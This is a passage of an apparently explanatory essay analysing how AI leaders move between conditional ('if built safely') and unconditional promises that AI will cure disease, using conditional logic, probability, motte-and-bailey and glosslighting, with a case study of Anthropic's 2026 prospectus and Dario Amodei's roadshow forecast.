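# Conditional and unconditional claims about AI's benefits in public argument

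## Promises with and without an "if", and how speakers move between them

People who build, fund or promote artificial intelligence often forecast that it will bring very large benefits, such as cures for major diseases or an end to poverty. Some of these forecasts are unconditional ("AI will cure cancer"), and others are conditional ("if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer"). Many of the people who make them also think that AI could go badly wrong, even causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, so in their own view the condition matters a good deal. The argument is about what happens when they leave the condition out and then put it back once somebody objects.

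A speaker can make both kinds of promise in a single speech. According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a November 2026 video for investors that cancer and several other diseases would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He then made a broader promise of an age of miracles, to which he added the condition "if we do this right".

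### What each sentence commits a speaker to

Taken literally, "AI will cure cancer" is a forecast about what will actually happen, and it is wrong if no cure comes, whatever the reason. "If AI is built safely, it will cure cancer" is a forecast only for the case in which people build and use AI without catastrophe or loss of human control (the safety condition). If the safety condition fails, the second forecast doesn't apply, so it can't be wrong.

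Philosophers still disagree about what "if" means, but Dorothy Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out a well-developed account that fits this case closely. On this account, you judge "if A, B" by supposing that A is true and asking how likely B would then be, given everything else you believe. If A turns out to be true, your statement has the force of a plain assertion of B, but if A turns out to be false, you asserted nothing about B, though you did express a belief. Edgington's example is the warning "If you press that switch, there will be an explosion." If the listener leaves the switch alone and nothing explodes, the warning still wasn't false, and it was useful because it gave the listener a reason to keep away.

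On that account the two sentences fare like this:

| How things turn out | "AI will cure cancer" | "If AI is built safely, it will cure cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condition holds, cure comes | Right | Right |
| Safety condition holds, no cure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Safety condition fails, cure comes anyway | Right | Lapses |
| Safety condition fails, no cure | Wrong | Lapses |

The bottom row is the important one because there, of the two speakers, only the one who promised unconditionally has to answer for the promise.

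Logic textbooks read "if A, B" differently, as true whenever A is false. On that reading, anyone who expected developers to get AI safety wrong would have to be nearly certain that AI will cure cancer if built safely, and just as certain that it will cure nothing if built safely. Edgington objects that you can think the Republicans will probably lose an election and still reject the claim that they will double income tax if they win. Likewise, pessimism about AI safety is no evidence for the conditional claim about cancer, which needs support from what a safe and capable system could do in medicine.

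### How much confidence the "if" takes away

Probability theory gives an exact relation between the two claims:

P(benefit) = P(benefit if safe) × P(safe) + P(benefit if not safe) × P(not safe)

P(benefit) is the probability that the cure comes, so it is how confident a speaker should be in the unconditional claim. P(benefit if safe) is the probability of a cure given that the safety condition holds, so it is how confident a speaker should be in the conditional claim. The cure can come whether or not the condition holds. Each product gives the probability of one of these two cases, and their sum is P(benefit).

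In an invented example, a speaker is 90% sure that AI will cure cancer if people build it safely, and 70% sure that they will. The speaker also allows a 5% chance of a cure if they don't, perhaps because it might arrive before things go wrong. The overall probability of a cure is then (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.05 × 0.3) = 0.645, or 64.5%. So this speaker, though nearly sure of the conditional claim, should be only moderately confident of the unconditional one.

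The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If P(safe) rises to 1, confidence in the two claims is equal, so a speaker who has no doubts about safety can drop the "if" without overstating their confidence. If P(safe) falls to 0.1, confidence in the unconditional claim falls to 0.135, while confidence in the conditional claim stays at 0.9. Edgington points out that conditional probabilities typically stay the same when the only relevant change is in the probability of the condition. Bad news about safety should therefore reduce confidence in the unconditional promise, but may not affect confidence in the conditional one. A speaker who believes such news and keeps promising cures with the same confidence probably has the conditional claim in mind, even if they leave out the "if".

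Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning gives no probability, but nobody who means it can treat safety as certain (P(safe) = 1).

"If" is weaker than "only if", so a listener who hears just the conditional claim learns nothing about the chance of a cure when the safety condition fails. If P(benefit if safe) is 0.9 and P(safe) is 0.7, P(benefit) can be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93, depending on that chance. Some speakers give more information. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the possible benefits of AI, describes the risks as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Read literally, that puts P(benefit if safe) close to 1, and it suggests that the benefits are unlikely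 if the risks are not overcome.

A speaker who puts the chance of a cure at 0.645 can honestly say "AI will probably cure cancer". "Probably" is a hedge, a word that weakens the speaker's commitment, but unlike a condition, it doesn't tell the listener what the outcome depends on. With the figures above, safety work that raised P(safe) from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a cure from 0.645 to 0.815. A listener who hears only "probably" wouldn't learn that the chance of a cure depends on safety.

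That listener also overlooks what could happen in the other 0.3. When an ordinary drug fails, patients still lack a cure but are mostly no worse off. A loss of control over powerful AI could leave them, and everyone else, far worse off than if nobody had tried, so the safety condition deserves more care than the usual caveats on a forecast.

### The conditions that "built safely" leaves out

Safety is only one of the things a promised cure rests on. There are at least four:

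1. The AI is capable enough to find a treatment that works.
2. The AI stays under human control, and nobody uses it to cause a catastrophe.
3. The treatment gets through clinical trials, and regulators approve it.
4. Patients can get it.

"Built safely" covers only the second condition, safety. Companies do sometimes state the first, that the AI be capable enough. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the company's principles, describes almost any human challenge as feeling surmountable "with a sufficiently capable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Drug developers tend to stress the third, proof in human trials. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, answered the 2026 cancer promise by calling randomized human proof "the long pole in the tent", the part that sets the pace for everything else. Marcus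 (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, quotes Ricks alongside Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer-drug company, who noted that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. The fourth condition, that someone pays for the treatment, gets the least attention, even though a licensed drug does nothing for a patient whose insurer or health service won't pay for it.

Ricks's and Kirchuk's objections would stand even if AI were perfectly safe, so a speaker cannot answer them by saying "I did say *if built safely*". That reply addresses someone worried about catastrophe, but not someone worried about trials.

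These extra conditions are part of P(benefit if safe) in the formula, where they are easy to forget. Even if AI is safe, the cure still requires capability, approval and access. The probability of getting all three is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. To reach 0.9 overall, a speaker must be about 0.965 sure of each step. A speaker who is 0.8 sure of each ends up at about 0.51 for the conditional claim. With the other invented figures unchanged, this lowers confidence in the unconditional claim from 0.645 to about 0.37. A deadline makes success even less likely, because every step must then happen in time.

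### When "safely" comes to mean "beneficially"

A conditional claim can also be empty because its condition already includes the promised benefit. Suppose a speaker uses "safely" to mean "in such a way that it benefits people". Then "if AI is built safely, it will benefit people" is true by definition. No event could count against it, because any AI that failed to benefit people would, by that definition, not have been built safely.

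Real definitions come close to this. OpenAI describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", and repeats the definition in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog. If "safely" is defined this way, the cancer sentence means roughly that if developers bring about AI's good effects and limit its bad ones, AI will cure cancer. That claim is almost empty if the speaker counts a cure for cancer among the good effects.

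On the generous reading, P(benefit if safe) in the formula rises to 1 and P(benefit if not safe) falls to 0, so P(benefit) equals P(safe) and all the uncertainty moves into P(safe). A speaker whose confidence in a cure is 0.645 must now put P(safe) at 0.645 as well. The conditional claim has become certain, but the listener knows no more about cancer than before. Worse, a listener who takes "safe" in its everyday sense of "not dangerous" may well think that a harmless AI is enough for a cure.

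OpenAI was describing a practice, and did not offer the definition as the first half of a forecast about cancer. The same statement of principles also contains a substantive condition, that people develop and operate AI "in accordance with human values and with humans in control". Control is the useful part of this condition because an inspector could check whether operators can shut a system down without knowing whether it has cured any patients.

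A rough test of any condition is whether someone could tell if it holds before learning whether the benefit came. "If people keep control of the system" passes, at least in principle. "If everything goes right" fails, because the absence of the benefit would itself show that something had gone wrong. A promise with that condition could never be proved false. Amodei uses the phrase to introduce the imagined future in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where it is an honest label for a sketch of the best case.

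### Motte and bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "Motte and Bailey Doctrine" for a position that joins a bold claim to a safe one. It was one of the rhetorical devices of postmodernist writers that he catalogued in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The name refers to a type of medieval castle. The castle exists for its bailey, a stretch of pleasant land behind a ditch, where people want to live but which they can only lightly defend. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and dank but very hard to capture. The inhabitants retreat to the motte when attackers press hard, and they return to the bailey when the attackers give up.

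In argument, the bailey is the claim that people want to hold, and the motte is, in Shackel's words, the "defensible but undesired position to which one retreats when hard pressed". In one of Shackel's early examples, Berger and Luckmann titled their 1967 book *The Social Construction of Reality*, but remarked early in the text that they meant the construction of belief, which is a more modest claim. Shackel also finds where Michel Foucault redefines "truth" and substitutes that definition into Foucault's grand sentences, which then become rather mundane remarks about institutions. Substituting OpenAI's definition into the cancer sentence, as above, uses the same method.

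In the case of AI, the bailey is "AI will cure cancer" and the motte is "if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer". The fit is imperfect because a good motte should be almost impossible to refute, and the conditional is still a bold claim about medicine. It protects the speaker from the objection that AI may be dangerous, but not from objections based on Ricks or the clinical trials. The conditional becomes hard to dispute only once "safely" has come to mean "beneficially", and by then it has almost no content.

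Shackel returned to the idea in 2014, after bloggers had taken it up, to correct people who called it a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel argued that a motte-and-bailey doctrine cannot be a fallacy, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions. Moving from one part of the doctrine to the other also doesn't usually change what the words mean. But the doctrine makes certain fallacies easy to commit. The basic one is to offer arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey, and its crudest form is "motte, therefore bailey".

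The same fallacy can occur in arguments about AI. Someone might argue convincingly that a controllable system with the skill of a great biologist would greatly speed up cancer research, and conclude that a cure is on its way. The argument supports a high P(benefit if safe), but the conclusion also requires a high P(safe), for which the argument gives no evidence.

The correction also affects who can be held to account. People accused of this manoeuvre sometimes reply that one person made the bold claim and another made the careful one, so nobody has cheated. That would be a good defence against a charge of fallacy, since a fallacy needs a single argument, but it fails against a charge about a doctrine. If several people declare their adherence to the same body of claims, critics can fairly object that some of them advance the bold claim (the bailey) under cover of others who defend the careful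 one (the motte). For example, one employee of a company may write the safety policy while another writes the advertisement. But the declared adherence has to be real, so a researcher who always states the condition isn't answerable for a stranger's unconditional promise just because both are hopeful about AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander did much to popularize the term, and *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014) restated it as a sequence of events. Someone makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, that person retreats to an obvious one, says it was the meaning all along and treats the challenger as silly. When the argument is over, the bold statement returns, often in front of a different audience. In one of Alexander's examples, sellers of quack remedies say that their product cures cancer. Faced with evidence, they say that patients need hope and that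 even a placebo can be a comfort. Then they go back to promising cures to people who know less.

Alexander also described a counterpart to the motte and bailey, the "weak man". A defender using a motte and bailey swaps a weak position for one that is easier to defend, while an attacker using a weak man swaps a strong position for a weaker one that some real but unrepresentative person holds. Two people who know both terms can therefore keep accusing each other. If a speaker nearly always states the condition, a critic who quotes the one sentence that omits it can be accused of using a weak man. There is a separate dispute about whether it is fair to accuse speakers of a motte and bailey when their listeners already know the condition. Alexander's remedy is to argue about specific propositions instead of vague clouds of ideas. That is fairly easy here, since the conditional and unconditional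 claims differ by a single clause.

### Slippage and a test for it

*Slippage*, a narrower term, means asserting the unconditional claim while defending only the conditional one. Several other practices superficially resemble it.

A speaker who moves between conditional and unconditional claims isn't necessarily lying. A liar says something they believe is false, but this speaker can be sincerely excited on stage and sincerely careful in an interview without ever comparing the two beliefs. Speakers can also mislead people without saying anything false. Edgington repeats an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which someone says of perfectly good mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live." The listener leaves them alone, so the sentence is true, but the speaker has still deceived the listener. Similarly, a speaker who thinks AI will almost certainly not be built safely may be reporting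 a real belief when they tell an audience that AI will cure cancer *if* built safely. But the audience will naturally assume that the speaker considers safety a serious prospect.

Exaggeration is also different from slippage. Someone who exaggerates claims more than the evidence supports, and when challenged may defend the claim or admit to having overstated it. A speaker who is asked about the dangers and answers "No, it will happen, the dangers are nonsense" may be badly wrong, but is defending the same claim that the audience heard. A speaker who changes their mind gives up the bold claim and does not return to it. At the moment of retreat this looks exactly like slippage, so listeners can tell the two apart only by what the speaker does later.

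The test for slippage therefore needs a record over time. Four questions cover most of it:

1. What did the speaker say first, word for word?
2. To whom?
3. What did the speaker say under challenge?
4. What did the speaker say afterwards, when the challenge had passed?

Suppose the head of an AI company tells donors at a dinner that AI will cure cancer. A week later, a journalist asks about the risk of losing control of such systems, and the executive answers, "Of course I meant if we build it safely." If the executive repeats the unconditional promise at another dinner a month later, that is slippage. If the executive instead says, "If we build it safely, AI will cure cancer," they have either changed their mind or clarified a loose phrase, and they deserve credit. If the executive never believed in a cure, the promise was a lie at both dinners, regardless of the interview.

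The first question requires reading the sentences on either side of a quotable line, since a condition may come just before or after the line and may or may not apply to it. The second matters because a condition stated in a long essay doesn't reach people who only saw the video. For the third, it helps to check what the challenge was about. A speaker who answers an objection about clinical trials by talking about trials has neither retreated to the safety condition nor defended the unconditional claim against the danger of catastrophe. The fourth requires looking at more than one occasion, because a single return to the unconditional claim may be the kind of carelessness anyone falls into when speaking without notes. Several returns, each after the speaker has publicly accepted the condition, are much harder to explain that way.

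## One promise in several versions during Anthropic's 2026 share sale

In autumn 2026 Anthropic offered its shares to the public for the first time. A company that does this in the United States has to file a prospectus, a legal document describing the business and its risks. Its executives also pitch the shares to investors in presentations called a roadshow. Between August and November, Amodei and Anthropic talked about medical cures several times, and the strength of their claims varied considerably.

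### Before the filing

On 15 August, with the listing expected within weeks, Amodei conceded on X that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, also quotes him on the best-known promise, that AI will cure cancer. Amodei wrote that telling people this had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that "most people think it is deceptive", and that "actually curing cancer" was what would work.

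Amodei used "deceptive" to report what most people think, and did not say that they were right or that the forecast was false. The criticism Amodei accepted was that the companies had promised great benefits and hadn't yet produced them. Adding "if built safely" to the promise would not answer that criticism. An OpenAI employee replied that even results might not be enough, since drug companies constantly deliver advances and remain among the least trusted businesses. Still, the post shows that Amodei knew, three months before the roadshow, how the unconditional promise sounds to most people.

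Amodei made another forecast on 23 September, while sharing news that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped to discover what may be a new gene-editing mechanism. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, Amodei thought that most diseases could be cured within five to ten years, hard as that sounds, if researchers can apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. The condition concerns how widely laboratories and drug companies use AI, not catastrophe. Mion (2026) reported the forecast in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, a headline that includes "could" and a deadline but leaves out the condition.

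### The prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the introductory paragraph, in which the company wrote that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". The company set a condition, hedged with "could", and described bringing cures within reach, which falls short of achieving them.

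The seven co-founders combined firm and hedged claims differently in a letter to investors released with the filing. Constantin quotes their belief, stated without an "if" or a "could", that AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". They hedged only the next step, "potentially curing" diseases including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Like "probably", "potentially" doesn't specify what the cures depend on. As an example of progress so far, they said Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Faster report writing is useful, but it doesn't shorten the slow part of a trial, in which patients take a drug and doctors wait to see what happens.

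The warning that made headlines is in the risk factors, the part of the prospectus where a company must list what could go wrong. There Anthropic described concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people do not build and run it with "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". According to the introductory paragraph, AI could bring cures within reach if it is managed well. An investor who read both passages would have the conditional claim and some idea of what happens if the condition fails, which most such claims leave out.

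The length of the risk factors is a poor guide to how strongly Anthropic made the point. Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. Many of those pages cover matters such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders and said little about dangers to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence about it does begin "Concerns have been raised", and Anthropic attributes the worry to people inside and outside the company without fully endorsing it.

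Anthropic makes a plainer admission about its existing safeguards against misuse and misbehavior in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), writing that they "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Because the safeguards have already been circumvented, this gives investors a firmer reason to doubt the safety condition than a report of other people's concerns does. Investors also had some help finding the admission, since the filing's cover refers them to the risk factors before they buy.

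### The roadshow video

The video came out on 10 November, two weeks after the filing. It runs about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), but most of the attention went to one sentence, in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

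Anthropic had written "could" in the prospectus, but here Amodei said "will" and gave a deadline. He also included mental illness, which the founders had not named in their list of diseases. The biggest change was in the outcome, because a disease can be curable and still be common. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis for decades, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Making cancer a relic of the past would require getting the treatments to nearly everyone who needs them.

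The only hedge left in the sentence is "I think", which, given its position, seems to apply more to the length of time than to the outcome. The "if" in Amodei's opening words ("if today we look at things like cancer") only introduces the examples and doesn't make the outcome conditional.

The real condition is in another sentence from the video: "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". It is vague and hardly easier to check than "if everything goes right". A third remark clarifies slightly what "right" might mean. Amodei said the company that "gets the risks right" will also be the one with the "license to operate".

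Constantin takes this remark as tying the promise to safety, but it does so only loosely, because Amodei was predicting which company society will trust to build the benefits. An investor could agree with him and still assume that some company will produce the cures.

### Where the "if" stood

Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so it matters whether "if we do this right" also covered the forecast about the four diseases. That depends partly on the order of the sentences, because speakers often state a condition once and mean it to apply to what follows. Suppose the head of a clinic says, "If we get the grant, we'll hire a nurse. The nurse will visit patients at home." The second sentence has no "if", but nobody would accuse the clinic of breaking a promise if the grant fell through and the visits never happened.

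If Amodei said "if we do this right" just before mentioning the four diseases, investors could have taken the same condition to apply to that forecast. If he mentioned the diseases first, investors heard an unconditional forecast and then a separate, broader promise with its own condition. If the two sentences were many minutes apart, the order would hardly matter.

The published accounts don't settle the order of Amodei's remarks. Constantin and TechSpot both quote the forecast first and write that he "added" the sentence about miracles, but reporters use "added" for almost any further remark, wherever it came. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), a blog post from the day of the video's release, transcribes a clip in which the forecast leads directly to the remark about the company that gets the risks right, without "if we do this right" between them.

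If the clip was uncut, the condition must have come before the forecast or after the remark about the company. The first order would reflect better on Amodei. If someone edited the clip, the condition could have come between the two, where TechSpot quotes it. So the forecast was unconditional as worded, but it is unclear whether it was unconditional in context.

### The version that spread

On the evening of 10 November an X user called NIK posted a clip of the forecast. NIK wrote in the caption that Anthropic's chief executive predicts the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years", and added "ACCELERATE", a slogan of people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The post had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it two days later.

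NIK's caption omits both "I think" and "if we do this right", although "predicts" marks the claim as a forecast. The clip Reece transcribed also lacks the condition, but it includes the remark about getting the risks right, so its viewers heard some talk of safety that people who read only the caption missed.

Critics then helped spread the caption. Many of the hostile replies Marcus collected are reposts that display NIK's wording beneath the criticism. One from Angela Rasmussen, which mocked Amodei with an allusion to the failed blood-testing company Theranos, had 265,000 views. Another, from the medical researcher Eric Topol, had 126,000. Both critics thought the forecast absurd or unattainable, but their reposts showed it to a large new audience without its condition.

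Some news outlets strengthened the forecast and others weakened it. Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) turned it into a promise that AI will cure cancer. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, made it milder, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) made it milder still. The two milder versions credit Amodei with a weaker forecast than the one in the video and still omit what the forecast depends on.

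*Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), did include the condition, saying that an age of miracles may come if people use AI properly. But the reporter also softened the forecast about the diseases from "will" to "may".

### What doctors and drug developers objected to

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, answered that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Topol used the same word about "all these diseases", though he described himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly called the forecast "not likely".

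Some of the objections are about biology. Ricks wrote that its map "is still largely a blank page" and expects steady, incremental progress. Rich Law, another of the critics Marcus quotes, estimated that data exists for under 1% of biology, and thought AI would probably help produce a few better drugs slightly faster. Marcus himself argues that cancer is more than one disease, so a single breakthrough would not end it.

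The forecast also covers four groups of diseases at once. If each had a 50% chance of becoming a relic within the decade, which is generous, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because a very capable AI would help with all of them, but the chance of all four still couldn't exceed 50%.

Other objections are about time. Law estimates that a drug needs five to eight years of clinical trials. To reach patients before November 2036, a drug would have to enter trials by late 2031 if they took five years, or by late 2028 if they took eight. That leaves two to five years to discover the drug and test it in animals, assuming the first attempt works.

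Another X user calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years to get from the first human trial to approval, and a mean of 14. At the median pace, a drug that entered trials on the day of the video would be approved just as the decade ended. A drug that took the mean time would have had to enter trials in 2022 to meet the same deadline. A post on X about 20 drugs is weak evidence, but even Law's shorter figures leave little time to spare.

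Future trials could be shorter than past ones. A trial of a drug with a dramatic effect can need fewer patients, and often less time, than a trial of one with a slight effect. Rod Wong, a physician who is bullish on AI, expects timelines to get "a lot shorter". But Wong also pointed out that developers aren't allowed to skip certain steps, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and dealings with the regulator. "Impossible" is therefore a little too strong for any single disease, though these points don't make the forecast likely.

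Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs the cancer-drug company, offered the more modest goal of turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as many now live with HIV. That would be an enormous benefit, but it would still fail to make cancer one of the "relics of the past".

These objections all concern the timetable and the biology, so "if built safely" would not answer any of them. The September condition would have answered them better, because clinical trials are one of the stages at which AI would have to help. Amodei could also have cited an older condition. EconoTimes points out that *Machines of Loving Grace* made the timeline depend on powerful AI emerging and set different goals for different diseases.

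### No public retreat

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have answered these objections or withdrawn any part of the forecast. Anthropic did tell Business Insider, for its story on the video, that it had opened a laboratory in San Francisco to explore how AI can support basic research in biology, according to a South Korean news report, *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것* (박, 2026). This comment shows that Anthropic is putting some effort into the field, but it neither defends nor qualifies the deadline.

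Later in November, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that what it calls Claude Science can drive breakthroughs in drug discovery. This claim is much smaller than the one in the video, but it would be a retreat only if Anthropic had offered it as a replacement.

Silence is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks, because lawyers commonly advise companies to say little around a share sale. An executive who regretted the sentence might have kept quiet for that reason alone.

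### Applying the test for slippage

The test starts with what the speaker said and to whom:

| Date | Speaker and audience | Claim about cures | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Amodei, to the public on X | The line that AI will cure cancer is a "cliché" | None |
| 23 September | Amodei, to the public | Curing most diseases in five to ten years could become a reality | AI helps at every stage of biomedical research and development |
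| 26 October | Anthropic, to investors | AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" | "If managed well" |
| 26 October | The founders, to investors | AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" major diseases | None, only a hedge |
| 10 November | Amodei, to investors | Four diseases "will be relics of the past" in under a decade | None in the sentence; "if we do this right" elsewhere in the video |

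The most careful wording came in the prospectus, and the boldest came last, in the sales video. Both were for prospective shareholders and appeared only two weeks apart. An investor who had read the prospectus already knew the condition. In Alexander's account of the motte and bailey, by contrast, the bold claim often comes back in front of new listeners who missed the argument. Most people who saw the clip on X probably hadn't read the prospectus, but a stranger wrote the caption, and Amodei isn't answerable for that wording.

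The third part of the test is what the speaker said when challenged. Doctors challenged the timetable, and the company's reported comment was about a laboratory. Nobody at Anthropic is on record as replying that the forecast had only ever meant "if managed well", and slippage requires that retreat. The fourth part, a return to the bold claim, can't be applied yet because there is no retreat to return from.

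In August Amodei admitted that the companies had not delivered and that most people find the line about cancer deceptive. In November, Amodei used a stronger form of that line. This may have been poor judgment, or Amodei may have expected investors to be more receptive than the public. Either way, it is a different fault from slippage, because Amodei had not retreated to the safety condition in August.

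Shackel's broader charge, which is about a doctrine rather than a single argument, fits better. Amodei is the chief executive and one of the seven founders behind the letter, so the careful and the bold wording come from people who openly share one set of claims. If someone raises the danger of catastrophe, Anthropic can point to "if managed well" in its prospectus while the video keeps circulating. So far it has had no reason to do this, because its critics in November asked about trials.

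## The critics' case that the public is misled

The doctors who answered Amodei in November were arguing about one forecast and its timetable. Other critics accuse the leaders of AI companies in general of misleading the public about the future. Some say that speakers drop the safety condition when they address the public and mention it only to people who object. Others object even to conditional claims such as "if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer", because they think such claims assume that the technology will bring the promised benefits and that everyone will share them.

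### A condition that only challengers hear

Critics who object to the missing condition start from the speakers' own admission that AI could end in catastrophe. The speakers make this admission in policy papers and prospectuses, which most people never read. Most people see a television interview or a post on X, where the forecast of benefits often comes without an "if". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI could help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Amodei wrote on X that it will "actually be possible to cure most human disease" in about five to ten years. Huffington (2026) quotes both remarks in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, and neither quotation includes a safety condition.

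Critics argue that the short, unconditional version earns the speaker goodwill from the public, investors and politicians. If a journalist then asks about catastrophe, or if safety fails and no cure comes, they say, the speaker can point to the long, conditional version, which is sincere and already on record.

Leaving out the condition also makes cautious people look like obstacles. The notes to Your Undivided Attention's *AI and Cancer*, a podcast episode with Dr Emilia Javorsky, explain the reasoning. If superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down, even because of its serious risks, stands between patients and the cure. The inference is much weaker when the condition is included, because safety work then raises the chance of a cure, and anyone who asks for more of it is helping patients. A listener who has heard only "AI will cure cancer" can't see that and will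 think that person is delaying the cure.

Some public promises are conditional. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quotes a 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that amazing things will be possible "if AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will". Altman added that "maybe with 10GW of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. These are real conditions, but they concern capability and computing power, and OpenAI wants investors and governments to help it meet them. Critics can fairly point out that Altman could also have included a condition about safety, even in a short post.

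### Glosslighting

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a related practice they call *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone glosslights by using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar, often emotionally powerful meaning, while remaining able to deny that meaning by pointing to the technical definition.

"Hallucination" is one of the critics' examples. The word ordinarily means a vivid experience of something that isn't there, but in AI it means a false or invented output, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. A reader who learns that a model "hallucinates" may picture a mind that misperceives the world. If somebody objects that the model has no perceptions, a researcher can answer that the word only ever meant a kind of statistical error.

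The word "alignment" matters more for the safety condition. LaCroix and colleagues write that the public takes it to mean harmony between AI and human values, while engineers usually work with narrow stand-ins, such as training a model on examples of which answers people prefer. The condition in a promise that begins "if AI is aligned" can therefore sound far more demanding than it is. A company could meet the engineers' standard and announce that its AI is aligned, and listeners would believe it had met theirs.

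A third example shows that a caveat can get lost even in the same document as the claim. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an influential paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, describes how to get language models to produce intermediate steps before an answer. Wei and colleagues left open in the text whether a model that does this is "actually 'reasoning'", but far more people see a paper's title than read its caveats.

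LaCroix and colleagues call an ambiguity "strategic" if speakers could foresee its effects and institutions reward it, even when the speakers sincerely mean the technical sense and don't intend to deceive. They argue that when lay readers nearly always take a word in its everyday sense, and writers have seen this happen many times, writers who keep using the word know it will be misunderstood. They call this "wilful disregard" and don't think that scare quotes or a footnote relieves writers of responsibility. Glosslighting therefore differs from insinuation as the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes it, because someone who insinuates intends the deniable message.

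The standard is practical because critics can apply it without knowing what an executive privately believes. But it could also condemn much of ordinary science, which uses many common words in special senses. LaCroix and colleagues accept that such words do little harm among specialists who share the background. They object when the audience is the general public and the likely misunderstanding is serious and avoidable. They compare such cases with "fitness" in Darwin's theory, a term whose everyday associations had terrible social consequences.

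Retreating to a narrower meaning is different from retreating to a condition. Suppose an executive says AI will cure cancer, and a doctor objects. The executive might answer, "By *cure* I meant that most patients will live at least five years." The wording of the promise is unchanged, but the benefit is smaller. Or the executive might answer, "I meant if we build it safely." The benefit is as large as before, but the executive now promises it only if AI is built safely.

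The two retreats also call for different checks. A listener can find a missing condition by comparing the two sentences, since one has a clause that the other lacks. A change of meaning leaves the words identical, so the listener has to ask for a definition. The Argument, an online magazine, shows how much the meaning of "cure cancer" can vary. Hassabis uses the phrase for tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and could gradually lead to new treatments. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a story about a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to treat his dog's cancer. Neither comes close to what most cancer patients would understand by a cure.

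A speaker can add a condition and change the meaning of its most important word at the same time, as when "safely" turns out to mean "beneficially" in the first section.

### Three studies of how AI leaders talk

Three researchers have examined the public language of AI leaders closely enough to test the complaint about the missing condition.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the answer to social problems, listing 19 influential executives and investors, gathering 32 texts, and keeping 14 for analysis. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025, and Altman, Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja wrote two each.

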